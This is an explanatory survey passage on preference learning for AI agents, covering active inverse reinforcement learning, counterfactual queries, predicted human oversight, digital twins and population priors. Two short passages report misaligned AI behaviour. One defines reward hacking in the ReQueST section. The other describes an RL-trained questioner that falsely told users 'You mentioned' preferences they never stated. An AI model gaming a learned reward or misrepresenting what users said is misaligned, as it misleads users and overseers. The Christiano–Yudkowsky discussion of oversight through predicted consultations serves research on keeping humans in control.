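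Agents can rarely choose tasks as freely as the first result requires. A household robot can't put its owner in a world where every situation offers a choice between staying forever and leaving, or set the stakes of each choice. Amin and colleagues themselves call this freedom a strong assumption. They also consider an agent that can't change the environment but can set the task rewards. In that case, the number of tasks in their guarantee again grows roughly with d², and the accuracy depends on how much the available options differ.

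More realistically, the agent might choose from a short list of environments, which in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) differ in how actions lead from state to state. The agent first goes through the whole list until its estimate of the reward is reliable, then requests demonstrations where it expects to learn the most. After n demonstrations, its error across the list is proportional to 1/n, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about twice as many demonstrations. The agent with complete freedom needs only one more. In experiments, the agent choosing from a list learned a reward that transferred as well as those learned by the comparison methods, with as few as a fifth of the demonstrations.

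### Requesting demonstrations in chosen states

In most work on *active IRL*, the agent chooses where in a single environment the demonstration should start. A self-driving car might ask its owner to show how they would merge in front of a lorry, because this situation rarely comes up in ordinary driving. Early methods asked for demonstrations where the agent was least able to predict what the person would do. This can waste queries, because an agent may already know which action is best and only be unsure how often the person picks it.

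Brown and colleagues proposed that the agent ask about states where it could be making a serious mistake. Their algorithm samples reward functions from the posterior and finds the best policy for the most probable one. For each state, it calculates how much this policy would lose under each sampled reward function and takes a pessimistic figure, such as the loss that only 5% of the sample exceeds. It asks the person what to do in the state with the highest figure, and stops when no figure is above a set threshold.

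In one of Brown and colleagues' grid worlds, some states led unavoidably to a blue square. The earlier method kept querying these states because it couldn't predict the person's action there. The risk-aware method queried other states instead, because no action could avoid the square. They also tested a version where the person marks the good and bad parts of a path that the robot shows them. A rival method based on information gain learned more from each of these queries, but it took about 14 minutes (866 seconds) to choose one, longer than most people would wait, while the risk-aware method took a hundredth of a second.

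Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a weakness in the risk-aware approach. A state can look risky because of a later decision. The trip to the airport may look risky from home only because the assistant doesn't know whether to take the taxi in town, and asking what to do at home may not resolve that uncertainty.

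Their own method tracks whether the agent's current choice in each state is right, nearly right or seriously wrong compared with every alternative. It then requests the demonstration that should reveal the most about these labels. This differs from learning the reward itself, because an agent that already knows to stay out of the lava doesn't need to find out exactly how bad lava is.

The agent is guaranteed to eventually find a policy whose regret is below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Regret is the reward lost compared with the best policy. As long as no policy meets this standard, there is always a state where a demonstration is expected to provide some minimum amount of information. The agent starts with finite uncertainty, so it can't need demonstrations forever. Earlier guarantees for active IRL assumed a perfect expert, and this is the first to cover a Boltzmann-rational one.

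The guarantee is useless for estimating how many demonstrations a person would have to give. The formula gives more than a trillion for a grid of 100 states with four actions each, when β is 4, ε and δ are 0.1, and each step into the future counts for a tenth less than the one before. In an experiment on a grid of that size, the agent met the same standard after about 50 single-action demonstrations. It used a variant of the method that gives more weight to the states the agent expects to visit.

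That variant clearly beat the older methods when the agent could start in only two places, which made much of the grid irrelevant. When it could start anywhere, the risk-aware method from 2018 did about as well. A third experiment included a jail that nobody could leave. One earlier method requested demonstrations from the jail every time, because all actions there were equally good, which made the expert's behaviour unpredictable. It learned nothing, while the new method found the best policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs. The experts in all these tests were simulated and followed the Boltzmann rule with a β that the agent knew.

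### Reading values from the surroundings

People also leave evidence of their values when nobody is watching. AIhub's *Learning what to do by simulating the past* (2021) gives the example of a house of cards. Anyone who finds one knows not to knock it over, because somebody must have put a lot of effort into building it.

*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this into an algorithm that needs no queries or demonstrations. In its main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase in the way. The robot sees that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room for some time.

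Suppose Alice has passed the vase 20 times, and someone who didn't care about it would have a 20% chance of breaking it on each pass. The vase would almost certainly survive all 20 passes if she cares about it, but would have only about a 1% chance (0.8²⁰) if she doesn't. An intact vase is therefore nearly 90 times as likely if she cares, which is far more evidence than a single comparison query usually provides.

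The algorithm does this calculation for the whole room. For any candidate weights, it adds up the probabilities of all the sequences of actions that could have led to the present state, assuming Alice is Boltzmann-rational with those weights. It then adjusts the weights to make the present state as probable as possible. Finally, it adds the inferred reward to the reward for the task Alice asked for.

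Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with two simpler rules in small grid worlds. One rule penalised any change to the room's features, and the other penalised actions that make some states harder to reach. All three methods protected the vase. In a room with a moving toy train, the rule against changes made the robot break the train immediately, since a broken train stays where it is. In another room the train ran on batteries, and one battery was already gone. The new algorithm inferred that Alice wanted the train running, so the robot put in the next battery. The two simpler rules treated using up a battery as a side effect to avoid, so the robot let the train stop unless Alice had explicitly asked it to keep the train running.

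The method failed when the vase was somewhere Alice had no reason to go. Her chance of breaking it was then close to zero whether or not she cared about it, so its survival was no evidence that she cared, and the robot walked through it. The robot did better when it wasn't given Alice's starting position, because its inference then included routes that would have taken her past the vase.

The robot also has to guess how long Alice has been active. If its guess is too high, it still learns what to avoid, but it underestimates how much she wants things done. Two apples in a basket after a few minutes suggest that she likes collecting apples, but only two after a whole day suggest that she hardly cares about it.

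These experiments relied on hand-written features and a perfect model of the environment, which are both hard to get in a real home. The approach also detects only preferences that people have acted on. For example, everyone wants oxygen in the air, but as Shah and colleagues note, it is not there because of anything people did. The approach may be most useful for giving the agent a sensible starting point, particularly about what to leave alone, before it asks questions.

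### Demonstrations first, then comparisons

Demonstrations are often clumsy and incomplete, but the agent can use comparison queries to ask about what they leave unclear. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* combines the two. The robot starts with one or more demonstrations, applies Bayes' rule to get a posterior, and uses that posterior as the prior for its comparison queries.

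The order of demonstrations and queries matters because the robot can use a demonstration to choose better questions, while the demonstration itself contains the same information whenever it arrives. Bıyık and his co-authors prove that starting with demonstrations yields at least as much information as the reverse order. Their proof is exact for a single question. For more than one, it assumes that a series of greedy choices made with the demonstration is at least as informative as a series made without it, which is plausible but not certain. In simulations, the order made a small but consistent difference.

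A single demonstration greatly reduced the number of comparisons the robot needed. With one demonstration and 10 comparisons, its estimate of the simulated person's weights was as accurate as with 30 comparisons alone in a driving task, 35 in a lunar landing task, and 20 in a task where a robot arm reached for a goal. Two more demonstrations sped up learning in the landing task and early in the driving task. With the robot arm, three demonstrations were worse than one, because good demonstrations were hard to give and poor ones led to confident but wrong estimates.

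The researchers then had 15 people train a real robot arm in two ways, with five demonstrations or with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. People thought the robot trained with comparisons did the task better, and they preferred training it that way, although they didn't find it easier. Many had struggled to steer the arm. In several cases, the robot trained only on demonstrations gave so much weight to avoiding an obstacle that it didn't reach for the goal when the obstacle was closer in the test. The comparisons seem to have corrected such errors. But the two robots learned from different amounts of data, so the study can't show how much of the improvement came from combining demonstrations with comparisons.

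### Aiming questions at what the demonstrations missed

When a person neglects some features, like the bystanders in the knife example, a demonstration can be worse than no information about those features. A robot that assumes the demonstration reflects everything the person cares about concludes that the bystanders don't matter, and it then has to use its first queries to correct this conclusion.

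Merker and colleagues let the robot discount this part of the evidence. The robot first sorts the features into those the person taught well, those the person neglected, and those that are irrelevant. It detects neglected features from each feature's variance across the demonstrations and uses a language model to pick out irrelevant objects. It then adjusts its posterior by keeping what it learned about the well-taught features, discarding what it learned about the neglected ones, and assuming that the irrelevant ones have weights near zero. Since most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the neglected features, choosing questions by information gain leads the robot to ask about them. The robot can also tell the person which feature it is unsure about and ask them to focus on it.

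In the simulations, a robot arm carried a utensil past a stove or a coffee cup past a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four distracting objects. In each of 20 cases, a simulated person gave 10 demonstrations that neglected one or two of the features that mattered. Merker and colleagues used the person's true reward function to score the paths the robot rated highest. On average, the adjusted prior beat the standard method by 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in the stove scene, when the person had neglected both the distance to a bystander and whether the utensil pointed at them. A version that only set the irrelevant features near zero helped less, so a large part of the benefit came from discarding misleading evidence.

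In simulation, when the person had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance declined as the number of queries grew. Someone who looks only at the distance to the bystander shows that more distance is better, but not how to weigh that against the cup's height.

In the user study, 12 people tried all four combinations of standard or adjusted prior, with or without explanations. For each combination they answered 10 queries in each of two tasks, one where the robot had poor information about the laptop and one where it had poor information about the bystander. The adjusted prior and the explanations each improved what the robot learned (p < 0.001 for both), and the explanations helped more with the adjusted prior. People also found the queries easier to answer and the workload lower with explanations. But they didn't feel better able to express what the robot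 needed to learn, and their rankings of the four combinations didn't differ reliably. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, a problem that also appeared in the simulations.

The study made the robot's task easier in two ways. Merker and colleagues told it which features had been neglected, so it never misidentified them. In the simulations, a robot that wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected performed worse at first and needed several queries to recover. The researchers also assigned participants the preferences they were to teach, and showed them three examples of good behaviour beforehand. People may find it harder to answer consistently when they have to decide for themselves how to weigh a bystander's safety against keeping a cup steady.

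## Using hypothetical situations and predicted answers

A person's observed behaviour only covers choices they have actually faced. An agent can handle other choices in two ways, both of which researchers call "counterfactual". It can ask what the person would prefer in a situation that hasn't happened, which gets more information out of each question. Or it can predict what the person would say if asked and act on that prediction, which replaces most questions.

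### Designing a situation worth asking about

In the airport example, suppose the assistant has narrowed v, the value of an hour, to either 30 or 50 dollars. Questions about the real routes can only test whether v is above 12 dollars (train against bus and taxi), 23 (train against two buses) or 28 (taxi against second bus). Someone who makes no mistakes gives the same three answers whether v is 30 or 50, so the assistant can't use these questions to find out which value is right.

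The assistant can instead ask which route the person would take if the one-hour train cost 54 dollars, while the bus and taxi still cost 34 and took an hour and a half. If we count the person's time as a cost, then at 30 dollars an hour the taxi route costs 79 dollars in total and the train 84. At 50 dollars an hour, the train costs 104 and the taxi route 109. The better route now depends on which candidate is right, so the person's answer is evidence about which one is. With a gap of only 5 dollars and the same β as before, the person would still pick the worse route 38% of the time. Higher stakes would reduce these mistakes too. If the faster route saved four hours and cost 160 dollars more, they would fall to about 2%.

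Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *CRED*, automated this kind of search for a delivery robot whose users disagree about speed, energy use and terrain. The name is short for counterfactual reasoning and environment design. For each query, the robot does the following:

1. Sample many candidate weights from the posterior and keep a few that differ strongly from each other.
2. Imagine an environment, for example a map where gravel has replaced some of the grass.
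3. Work out the best route in that environment under each of the candidates.
4. Calculate the information gain for every pair of these routes and keep the best pair.
5. Try other environments, then show the person the best pair found in any of them.

The robot can't try every environment, because a grid of 225 cells with four types of terrain has more than 10¹³⁵ possible layouts. CRED therefore compresses each layout into a shorter list of numbers and searches with *Bayesian optimisation*, which uses the environments tried so far to estimate which others are likely to give a high information gain, and tries those next. This is still slow, because the robot has to plan a new route for each candidate in each environment.

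Tung and colleagues tested CRED on 10 simulated users with different weights. In one task, the robot learned on one grid map and then found routes on three others. In a second, it learned on a small made-up street network and then found routes on real streets from OpenStreetMap. CRED found the right weights within 15 queries. The next-best method, which picked the most informative pair from a set of randomly generated routes, took about 25 and did not always find them. On the new grid maps, the robot trained with CRED earned 0.7% less reward than a robot that knew the true weights, compared with 4.4% less for the next-best method. On the real streets, both methods did almost perfectly, and the difference between them could be due to chance.

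Neither half of CRED helped much alone on the grid maps. A version that compared the candidates' routes but never changed the environment fell 4.5% short, and one that changed the environment but generated routes from its average estimate fell 4.8% short. This makes sense given the airport example, where 30 and 50 dollars an hour lead to the same route until somebody changes the fare.

### Tests with people

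In a later, longer version of *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues asked 25 people to teach a robot arm to carry coffee across a cluttered table and a delivery robot to choose a route. Each person answered six queries per task with each of three methods. The table gives median results. Accuracy is the correlation between the learned and true rewards. Ease of choosing runs from 1 to 7, and lower workload is better.

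| Method | Accuracy, table | Accuracy, route | Ease of choosing | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 | 1.83 |
| Random motions in random environments | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 | 2.67 |
| Current best guess with random variations | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 | 2.33 |

CRED's lead was statistically significant in both tasks, except over the random motions in the table task. In the route task, random motions had done as well as CRED with simulated users, because these routes didn't have to reach the destination and so could differ in more ways. People found them harder to interpret, and CRED did clearly better. A simulated user can compare any two routes by adding up their features, so testing with simulated users doesn't reveal when a question makes little sense to a person.

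### Asking about danger without visiting it

Hypothetical questions are also useful when some behaviour is too dangerous to try. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed an early method for this, called ReQueST. The agent first learns a model of how its environment works, then uses it to generate imagined behaviour. The user labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and several neural networks learn the reward function from these labels.

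ReQueST generates four kinds of imagined behaviour for the user to label. The first covers situations where the networks disagree, since a label there is likely to change their predictions. The second has the highest predicted reward, which gives the user a chance to spot *reward hacking*, meaning behaviour that scores well only because the learned reward function is wrong. The third has the lowest predicted reward, which lets the user check whether the agent has learned correctly what is dangerous. The fourth is unlike anything the user has labelled before.

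In one test, the agent had to reach a goal in a square without entering a trap. During training it started in the corner near the goal, far from the trap. Reddy and colleagues then moved its starting point to the trap's corner. Agents that could only ask about things they had done had never come across the trap, and they failed in 75% of the final runs. ReQueST had asked about imagined positions all over the square, so it learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

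The users were simulated, and Reddy and colleagues designed this test so that ordinary queries would fail. The safety argument also has a gap, because the agent needs data to learn its model of the environment, and in these experiments the data came from random actions, which can be unsafe. Reddy and colleagues reply that the agent can reuse one model for many tasks, or learn it from safe demonstrations and records of past failures.

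### What hypothetical answers leave out

The agent would often learn most from the least realistic questions. ReQueST has a setting that controls this trade-off, and the best value depended on the task. In the trap task, the agent had to be free to ask about positions it couldn't have reached. In a car racing game, it learned most when it asked only about situations that were possible according to its model. Reddy and colleagues warn that if nothing keeps the questions realistic, users may not understand what they are looking at.

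Even a clear hypothetical question differs from a real choice, because the answer has no consequences. Someone who says they would pay 54 dollars for the train doesn't have to pay it, and may be describing how they would like to act. IRL avoids this problem by using choices that had real consequences. An agent that asks hypothetical questions could use a lower β, but this only accounts for random mistakes. If people consistently overstate what they would pay, more answers will make the agent more confident in an estimate that is too high.

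Tung, Hayes and Roncone acknowledge that the agent also has to assume the same weights apply in the imagined situation and the real one. But a person may not mind a robot crossing the grass in a park and object strongly when it crosses their own lawn. If the robot has a single feature for grass, it will wrongly apply the person's answer about the park to the lawn.

The 25-person user study couldn't test either problem because, as in Merker and colleagues' study, the researchers told participants what to prefer, such as keeping the coffee away from electronics.

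### Acting on a predicted answer

The other idea saves queries by rarely asking the person. Paul Christiano, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, described it in *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay on Arbital, a website for explanations and debates about AI alignment. He was thinking of systems that make too many decisions for anyone to approve one by one, such as a program that buys and sells assets. Whenever the system needs a person's judgement, it tosses a coin that comes up heads with a very small probability, such as 0.001%. On heads, it sends the case to the person, who can take hours or days over it. Either way, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction immediately.

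At a probability of 0.001%, or one in 100,000, ten million decisions lead to about

10,000,000 × 0.00001 = 100 consultations.

If the person spends an hour on each, that takes 100 hours. Approving all ten million decisions at ten seconds each would take nearly 28,000 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work.

The coin turns a vague question ("what would this person think?") into an ordinary conditional prediction, P(answer | heads). The real consultations provide correct answers to learn from. In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano compares this method with the usual way of training a model, where developers train on collected examples and then release the model into a world that may differ from them. Here any decision may become a training example, and the coin determines which ones do only after the system has decided. The cases the person checks are therefore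 a fair sample of all the cases, provided the system can't predict the coin. Because consultations continue, the system can also learn about changes in the world or in the person's views.

### Why somebody still has to answer

If the probability of asking the person were zero, the system would never receive a real answer, and "what the person would say on heads" would describe an event that never happens. Christiano thinks a sophisticated enough predictor might still predict the answers, but he gives two reasons to keep the probability above zero. First, someone who has to judge a case only once a century will have forgotten how. Second, the predictor needs data, though perhaps not much if it can draw on other knowledge. In Christiano's example, anyone who hears "Please be careful with those boxes" can predict that the speaker would object to a plan that involves dropping them, even with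 no data about dropped boxes.

A weaker predictor needs to consult people regularly, but a personal assistant may consult its user too rarely. If it makes 50 decisions a day and consults its user on each with a probability of 0.001%, it will ask a question about once every five and a half years. Even at 1%, it will ask only every other day. Christiano suggests sharing the data among many similar systems. One overseer could then be responsible for thousands of machines and review a few decisions a day, and every machine would learn from every review. This works well when the same person's judgement applies to all the machines. Assistants that serve different people can share much less, because one user's answers are only indirect evidence about another's, like the evidence used to build priors from many people.

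Christiano argues that with a good predictor, any failure must have one of two causes. Suppose the assistant books a flight with a 25-minute connection, and the traveller misses the second plane. If the traveller would have rejected the booking, the predictor was wrong about them. If they would have approved it, asking them wouldn't have prevented the failure. A good predictor may even do better than asking someone who is short of time, because it can predict in a second what they would conclude after an afternoon's thought. We can test this by recording real decisions, letting people deliberate about them at length, and checking whether the system or a hurried human comes closer to what they conclude.

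### Failing in just the cases that matter

This leaves the question of how often the predictor will be wrong, and when. Christiano debated this with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for early work on the dangers of advanced AI, in the comments on Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*. Christiano asked readers to imagine taking an AI system that is safe as long as it consults its user and replacing most of the consultations with predictions of the user's answers. Christiano claimed that the new system could fail catastrophically only if it mispredicted the user or if the original system would have failed too.

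Yudkowsky (2015) mostly accepted this claim but doubted that the systems we would want to build could predict their users reliably at the most critical moments. In Yudkowsky's example, a person can see into ten barrels and the AI can't. The first nine contain red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts that the person will say "red" for the tenth too, but that barrel contains white balls. The prediction was reasonable given the data, but the person finds it absurd. Yudkowsky argued that human judgement may likewise depend on something the AI has no access to, and that this may not show until "some critical new case", which is exactly when we would want a real person to answer.

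Yudkowsky also worried about small errors that add up. If a user has a 1% chance of raising some vital concern in each round of instructions, and the rounds are independent, a real user would raise it at least once in 100 rounds with a probability of 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A system that always acts on the most likely answer would miss the concern, because in every round the most likely answer is that the user says nothing.

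Christiano had already replied to the general doubt about prediction, writing that errors will happen but the resulting failures "don't look malignant". A system that misjudges its user will do something they don't quite want for a while, which is very different from competently pursuing its own goals. Predicting that users don't want to be killed also takes no subtle understanding of human values. As a further safeguard, a classifier could flag any instruction if there is at least a 1% chance that the user would strongly object to it.

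That classifier would catch the concern that comes up once in 100 rounds. It would help with the barrels only if the predictor were unsure enough about the next one. By Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate, the chance that the next barrel is different after nine red ones is 1 in 11, which is more than enough for a warning. After a thousand red barrels the chance is about 0.1%, and the classifier would let the tragic exception through. Christiano did not directly answer the barrels example in the discussion.

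Choosing consultations at random doesn't solve this problem either. The checked cases will resemble the unchecked ones overall, but a small sample will usually miss a rare type of case. If one decision in 10,000 is of some critical type, ten million decisions include about 1,000 of them, but 100 random consultations have only a 1% chance of including any.

Christiano later described a more selective approach, in which people would review the decisions where their feedback would reduce uncertainty the most (Kumar, 2016, *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*). For example, a phone that has interrupted a call with a calendar reminder for the first time would submit that decision for review. This finds rare cases much faster, but the reviewed cases are no longer a fair sample, so a cautious designer would keep some random consultations. It also finds only cases that the system recognises as unusual,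 and the system may not recognise the tenth barrel as one. A summary of Christiano's research project in Kumar's article lists harm from wrong predictions about the human operator as one of two problems the project had to solve.

### How well language models predict one person

With language models, researchers can now test such predictions on thousands of people. They give a model a long record of one person's answers and have it answer new questions as that person would. They call the result a *digital twin*.

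*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) summarises two early results. Park and colleagues built twins of 1,052 people and reported a score of 86% on questions from a large US social survey. Twins in the Twin-2K-500 dataset, based on more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 people, had an accuracy of 71.7%, or a score of 87.7%. Researchers adjust these scores for people's own consistency by dividing a twin's accuracy by how accurately the person's own answers predict what they say two weeks later (*Synthetic Personalities*, 2026). The Twin-2K-500 figures imply that people's own answers predicted their later ones with only about 82% accuracy.

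However, a high score doesn't show that the twin captures anything specific to the individual. If 90% of travellers refuse a 4 a.m. flight, a model that predicts "no" for everyone is 90% accurate but wrong about everyone who would accept. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics from hiring algorithms to sharing misinformation, and varied how much information about each person they gave the model.

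| What the model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| (Random answers) | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Accuracy here is 1 minus the average error as a share of the scale. Nearly all of it came from knowing how people in general answer. The 500 answers, which took people almost two and a half hours to give, did not reliably improve accuracy over using only age, income, politics and other basic facts. They did improve the correlation, which measures whether the twins rank people correctly, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people.

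Peng and colleagues show how a twin can get better at ranking people without its predictions getting closer to their answers. In their example, two people with similar demographics rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 out of 7. The model predicts 3 for both from demographics alone, and 3 and 5 with full information. The full-information predictions are in the right order, but each is still off by one point. An agent could correct a constant error like this with a few real answers. But Wang and colleagues point out that real answers can't add information about individuals that the predictions lacked.

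Wang and colleagues used 12 classic experiments from Twin-2K-500 to check whether digital twins capture differences between individuals. They subtracted the average answer in each experimental condition, so that only those differences remained. The median correlation between twins and people was then 0.028. In an experiment on how choices are framed, the twins showed an effect of 0.94 standard deviations, not far from the 0.76 in humans, but the correlation for individuals was 0.003. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar pattern for personality tests, where most models stayed close to a typical profile regardless of the person.

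The errors are also systematic. In 154 of Peng and colleagues' 164 outcomes, the twins' answers varied less than people's did. The twins showed more factual knowledge than people did, and they did worse on topics where some answers are more socially acceptable than others. The twins were also less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or strong political views. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026), which used a Dutch survey panel, found no large gaps by gender, age group or household stage. Systematic errors are a serious weakness in an agent that acts on predicted answers, because people with unusual values have the most to lose when it doesn't ask them.

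Newer models have not fixed this so far. Peng and colleagues found no improvement with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro over GPT-4.1. Wang and colleagues, whose tests included GPT-5.4, found that newer models were better in some respects but not reliably more informative about individuals. Choosing which evidence to give the model looks more promising. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) gave a small model a learned selection of relevant information instead of a person's full survey record. The share of answers the model predicted exactly rose from 57.3% to 62.3%. Against answers the same people gave at another time, it rose from 55.8% to 62.6%.

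These tests are probably harder than the task Christiano had in mind. In them, a model has to predict opinions on unrelated topics from a general survey, while a human in the counterfactual loop would keep answering questions about the decisions the system makes. In the donor heart study, about 40 comparisons were enough to predict three quarters of a person's further choices of the same kind, compared with half by guessing. The measures are too different to compare this result directly with the twins, but it suggests that a few dozen answers about the decision at hand can be more useful than 500 about other topics.

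## Starting from what is known about other people

So far the travel assistant has started with a uniform prior for every new customer. A company that has booked trips for thousands of people can do better. Its records show roughly what travellers pay to save an hour and which preferences tend to go together, so one answer can help the assistant predict several others.

### One answer, several predictions

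Suppose the company's past customers fall into two types:

| Type of traveller | Share of customers | Would pay 50 dollars to save an hour | Wants a refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Holiday | 60% | 20% | 10% |

Before it asks anything, the assistant puts the chance that a new customer wants a refundable ticket at 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 38%. It then asks whether they would pay 50 dollars to save an hour, and they say yes. By Bayes' rule,

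P(business | yes) = (0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2) = 0.36 / 0.48 = 75%

The chance that they want a refundable ticket is now 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 62.5%. If they had said no, the chance would have dropped to about 15%. Either way, the assistant has learned something about refunds without asking about them.

This works only because the two preferences are correlated across people. If both types wanted refundable tickets equally often, the answer about time wouldn't change the prediction. The calculation also assumes that the type accounts for the whole correlation, so among business travellers, those who would pay for the hour must be no more likely to want a refundable ticket than the others.

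### Learning the correlations from complete profiles

Recommender systems have long used such correlations to suggest products to new customers. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses them to tailor a language model's responses. A *cold start* is a first encounter with a user the system has no data about. In the paper's example, two people ask how to treat lower back pain without thinking to say who they are or what kind of answer they want. One is a physical therapist who wants anatomical detail, and the other is a patient who wants simple advice in plain language.

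The method is called CAPE (Pep in an earlier version), and it works as follows:

1. Before serving anyone, collect complete profiles showing what many people prefer on every criterion, such as detail, humour or worked examples. Learn from these how well each preference predicts the others.
2. For a new user, start from the resulting prior, which is a belief about a hidden description of the user. The description can be a type, as in the table above, or a list of numbers.
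3. Ask about the criterion with the highest information gain.
4. Update the belief by Bayes' rule, and repeat until the query budget runs out.
5. Predict the whole profile, including the criteria that never came up, and pass it to a language model that writes the response.

All the training happens in step 1. The version Bose and colleagues tested uses linear regression and has about 12,000 parameters, while the language models they compared it with have 8 billion. This version chose questions by information gain in one of the four test domains, and by a simpler rule in the other three, favouring the criteria whose answers are hardest to predict.

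The test problems came from *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025), which tests how well language models discover what a user wants. Each domain had 100 problems, with 50 users per problem. Between 20 and 30 criteria could matter for each problem, and CAPE considered the 15 most relevant, but a typical user cared about only two to four. If a user cares about three of the 15, an agent that asks five questions about criteria picked at random will ask about one of those three on average.

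A language model simulated each user, with instructions to answer briefly and volunteer nothing. Another model scored how well the final response suited the user. In the table, 0 is the score of a generic response and 100 is the score of a response written with the user's full profile.

| Method | Questions | Medicine | Mathematics | Social situations | Common sense | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
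| CAPE | 5 | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 | 80.8 |
| Average user's preferences | 0 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 | 75.5 |
| Reinforcement learning | 5 | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 | 68.5 |
| Language model told to ask good questions | 5 | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 | 25.3 |

Bose and colleagues emphasise the comparison between CAPE and reinforcement learning, which needed 2.5 times as many questions to reach the same score in mathematics and seven times as many in medicine. In the other two domains, reinforcement learning did worse after 15 questions than CAPE did after one.

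But treating everyone as the average user, shown in the second row of the table, takes no questions and still beat reinforcement learning in three of the four domains. So reinforcement learning was a weak baseline, and most of CAPE's score came from the prior. CAPE's five questions added about five points, roughly a fifth of the remaining gap.

Even those five points depended on the correlations. When Bose and colleagues removed the correlations, so that each answer gave information only about the criterion it addressed, the score barely rose above that of the average user. The choice of questions mattered much less, since five chosen questions did about as well as six random ones.

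### Why reinforcement learning asked everyone the same questions

The reinforcement learning system was a language model that asked five questions and then received a single score for its final response. Training made high-scoring conversations more likely. In mathematics, the trained model asked every user the same questions, regardless of their answers. In one medical problem, it asked eight users with entirely different preferences the same first three questions, about hands-on checks, storytelling and avoiding errors. The users said they had no strong preference in reply to four in five questions, and the model continued with the same list.

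Bose and colleagues blame the single score, which measures how well the whole conversation went but not which question helped. With 15 criteria there are 360,360 possible sequences of five questions (15 × 14 × 13 × 12 × 11), before counting the different answers. A fixed list of questions that does tolerably well on average is far easier to find than a strategy that adapts to each person. CAPE learned from the same profiles, but from each preference separately, so it didn't need to infer which question had helped.

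In one variant of the training, in which the simulated users elaborated on their answers, the model also learned to open its questions with "You mentioned" and then cite preferences that the user had never expressed. The simulated users went along with this, which a real person probably wouldn't.

These results don't rule out that reinforcement learning can produce good questions, because the system had to learn the correlations and the questioning strategy at the same time. Bose and colleagues suggest a fairer test, in which the system would start with CAPE's knowledge of the correlations and get a reward after each answer for what that answer revealed.

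### A language model as the source of the prior

CAPE needs complete profiles from many people, and a new service has none. In *Agentic-Priors*, Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026) instead gave a language model details about a Swiss traveller, such as age, income and the purpose of the trip. They asked it how many francs this person would pay to save an hour, which is the travel assistant's v. They centred a bell-shaped prior over the weights on the model's estimates, then updated it with Bayes' rule as the person made choices.

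Arcanjo and colleagues tested these priors on seven datasets of real people's choices between things like cars, beers, credit cards and ways to travel. Six datasets came from surveys with hypothetical options, and the seventh recorded actual trips in London. Before the first observed choice, the language model's prior predicted choices 5 to 40 percentage points more accurately than an uninformed prior centred on zero. The largest gain was on the London trips, where the language model's prior was right 61.9% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a prior fitted to the choices of other Londoners.

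Arcanjo and colleagues compared the language model's prior with priors fitted to surveys of different sizes. One measure was *log-loss*, which penalises a wrong prediction more heavily the more confident it was. By that measure, the language model's prior did about as well as one fitted to a survey of roughly 6 to 40 people. By accuracy, it matched a survey of about six people at most, except for beer, where it matched a survey of about 65. A company that can survey 50 customers will therefore usually do better with the survey.

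Most of the prior's value came from the language model's information about the type of decision. On most of the datasets, leaving out information about the individual made little difference. Updating with Bayes' rule also mattered. When the same language model was instead given a person's past choices in its prompt and predicted the next ones directly, it was up to 18 points less accurate and never significantly better.

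A language model can also build a prior from the person's own words. In *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2025), someone tells a route planner that they like safe routes with few turns and don't mind how long the drive takes. The language model converts this into probabilities over the weights for safety, turns and so on, and the answers to comparison queries then correct them:

P(w | answers, remarks) ∝ P(answers | w) · P(w | remarks)

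The first factor on the right is the Bradley-Terry rule, and the second comes from the language model. The person can also explain a choice, which changes the second factor. If the person says that two routes are too similar to compare, the language model uses that response to screen out later questions the person would probably find too hard.

### A language model as the interviewer

In all these methods, someone must choose in advance which features or criteria the agent can ask about. A language model can write its own questions, so it can ask about things nobody listed. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, call this *generative active task elicitation* (GATE). They tested it on 388 people in experiments with preregistered analyses.

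Each person spent up to five minutes with one method. Some answered open-ended or yes-or-no questions from GPT-4, or judged examples it invented. Others wrote their own instructions, and in one task some labelled existing examples. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgements on new cases. The three tasks covered which news articles they would like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses they thought were valid. People's beliefs about valid email addresses differ and are often mistaken.

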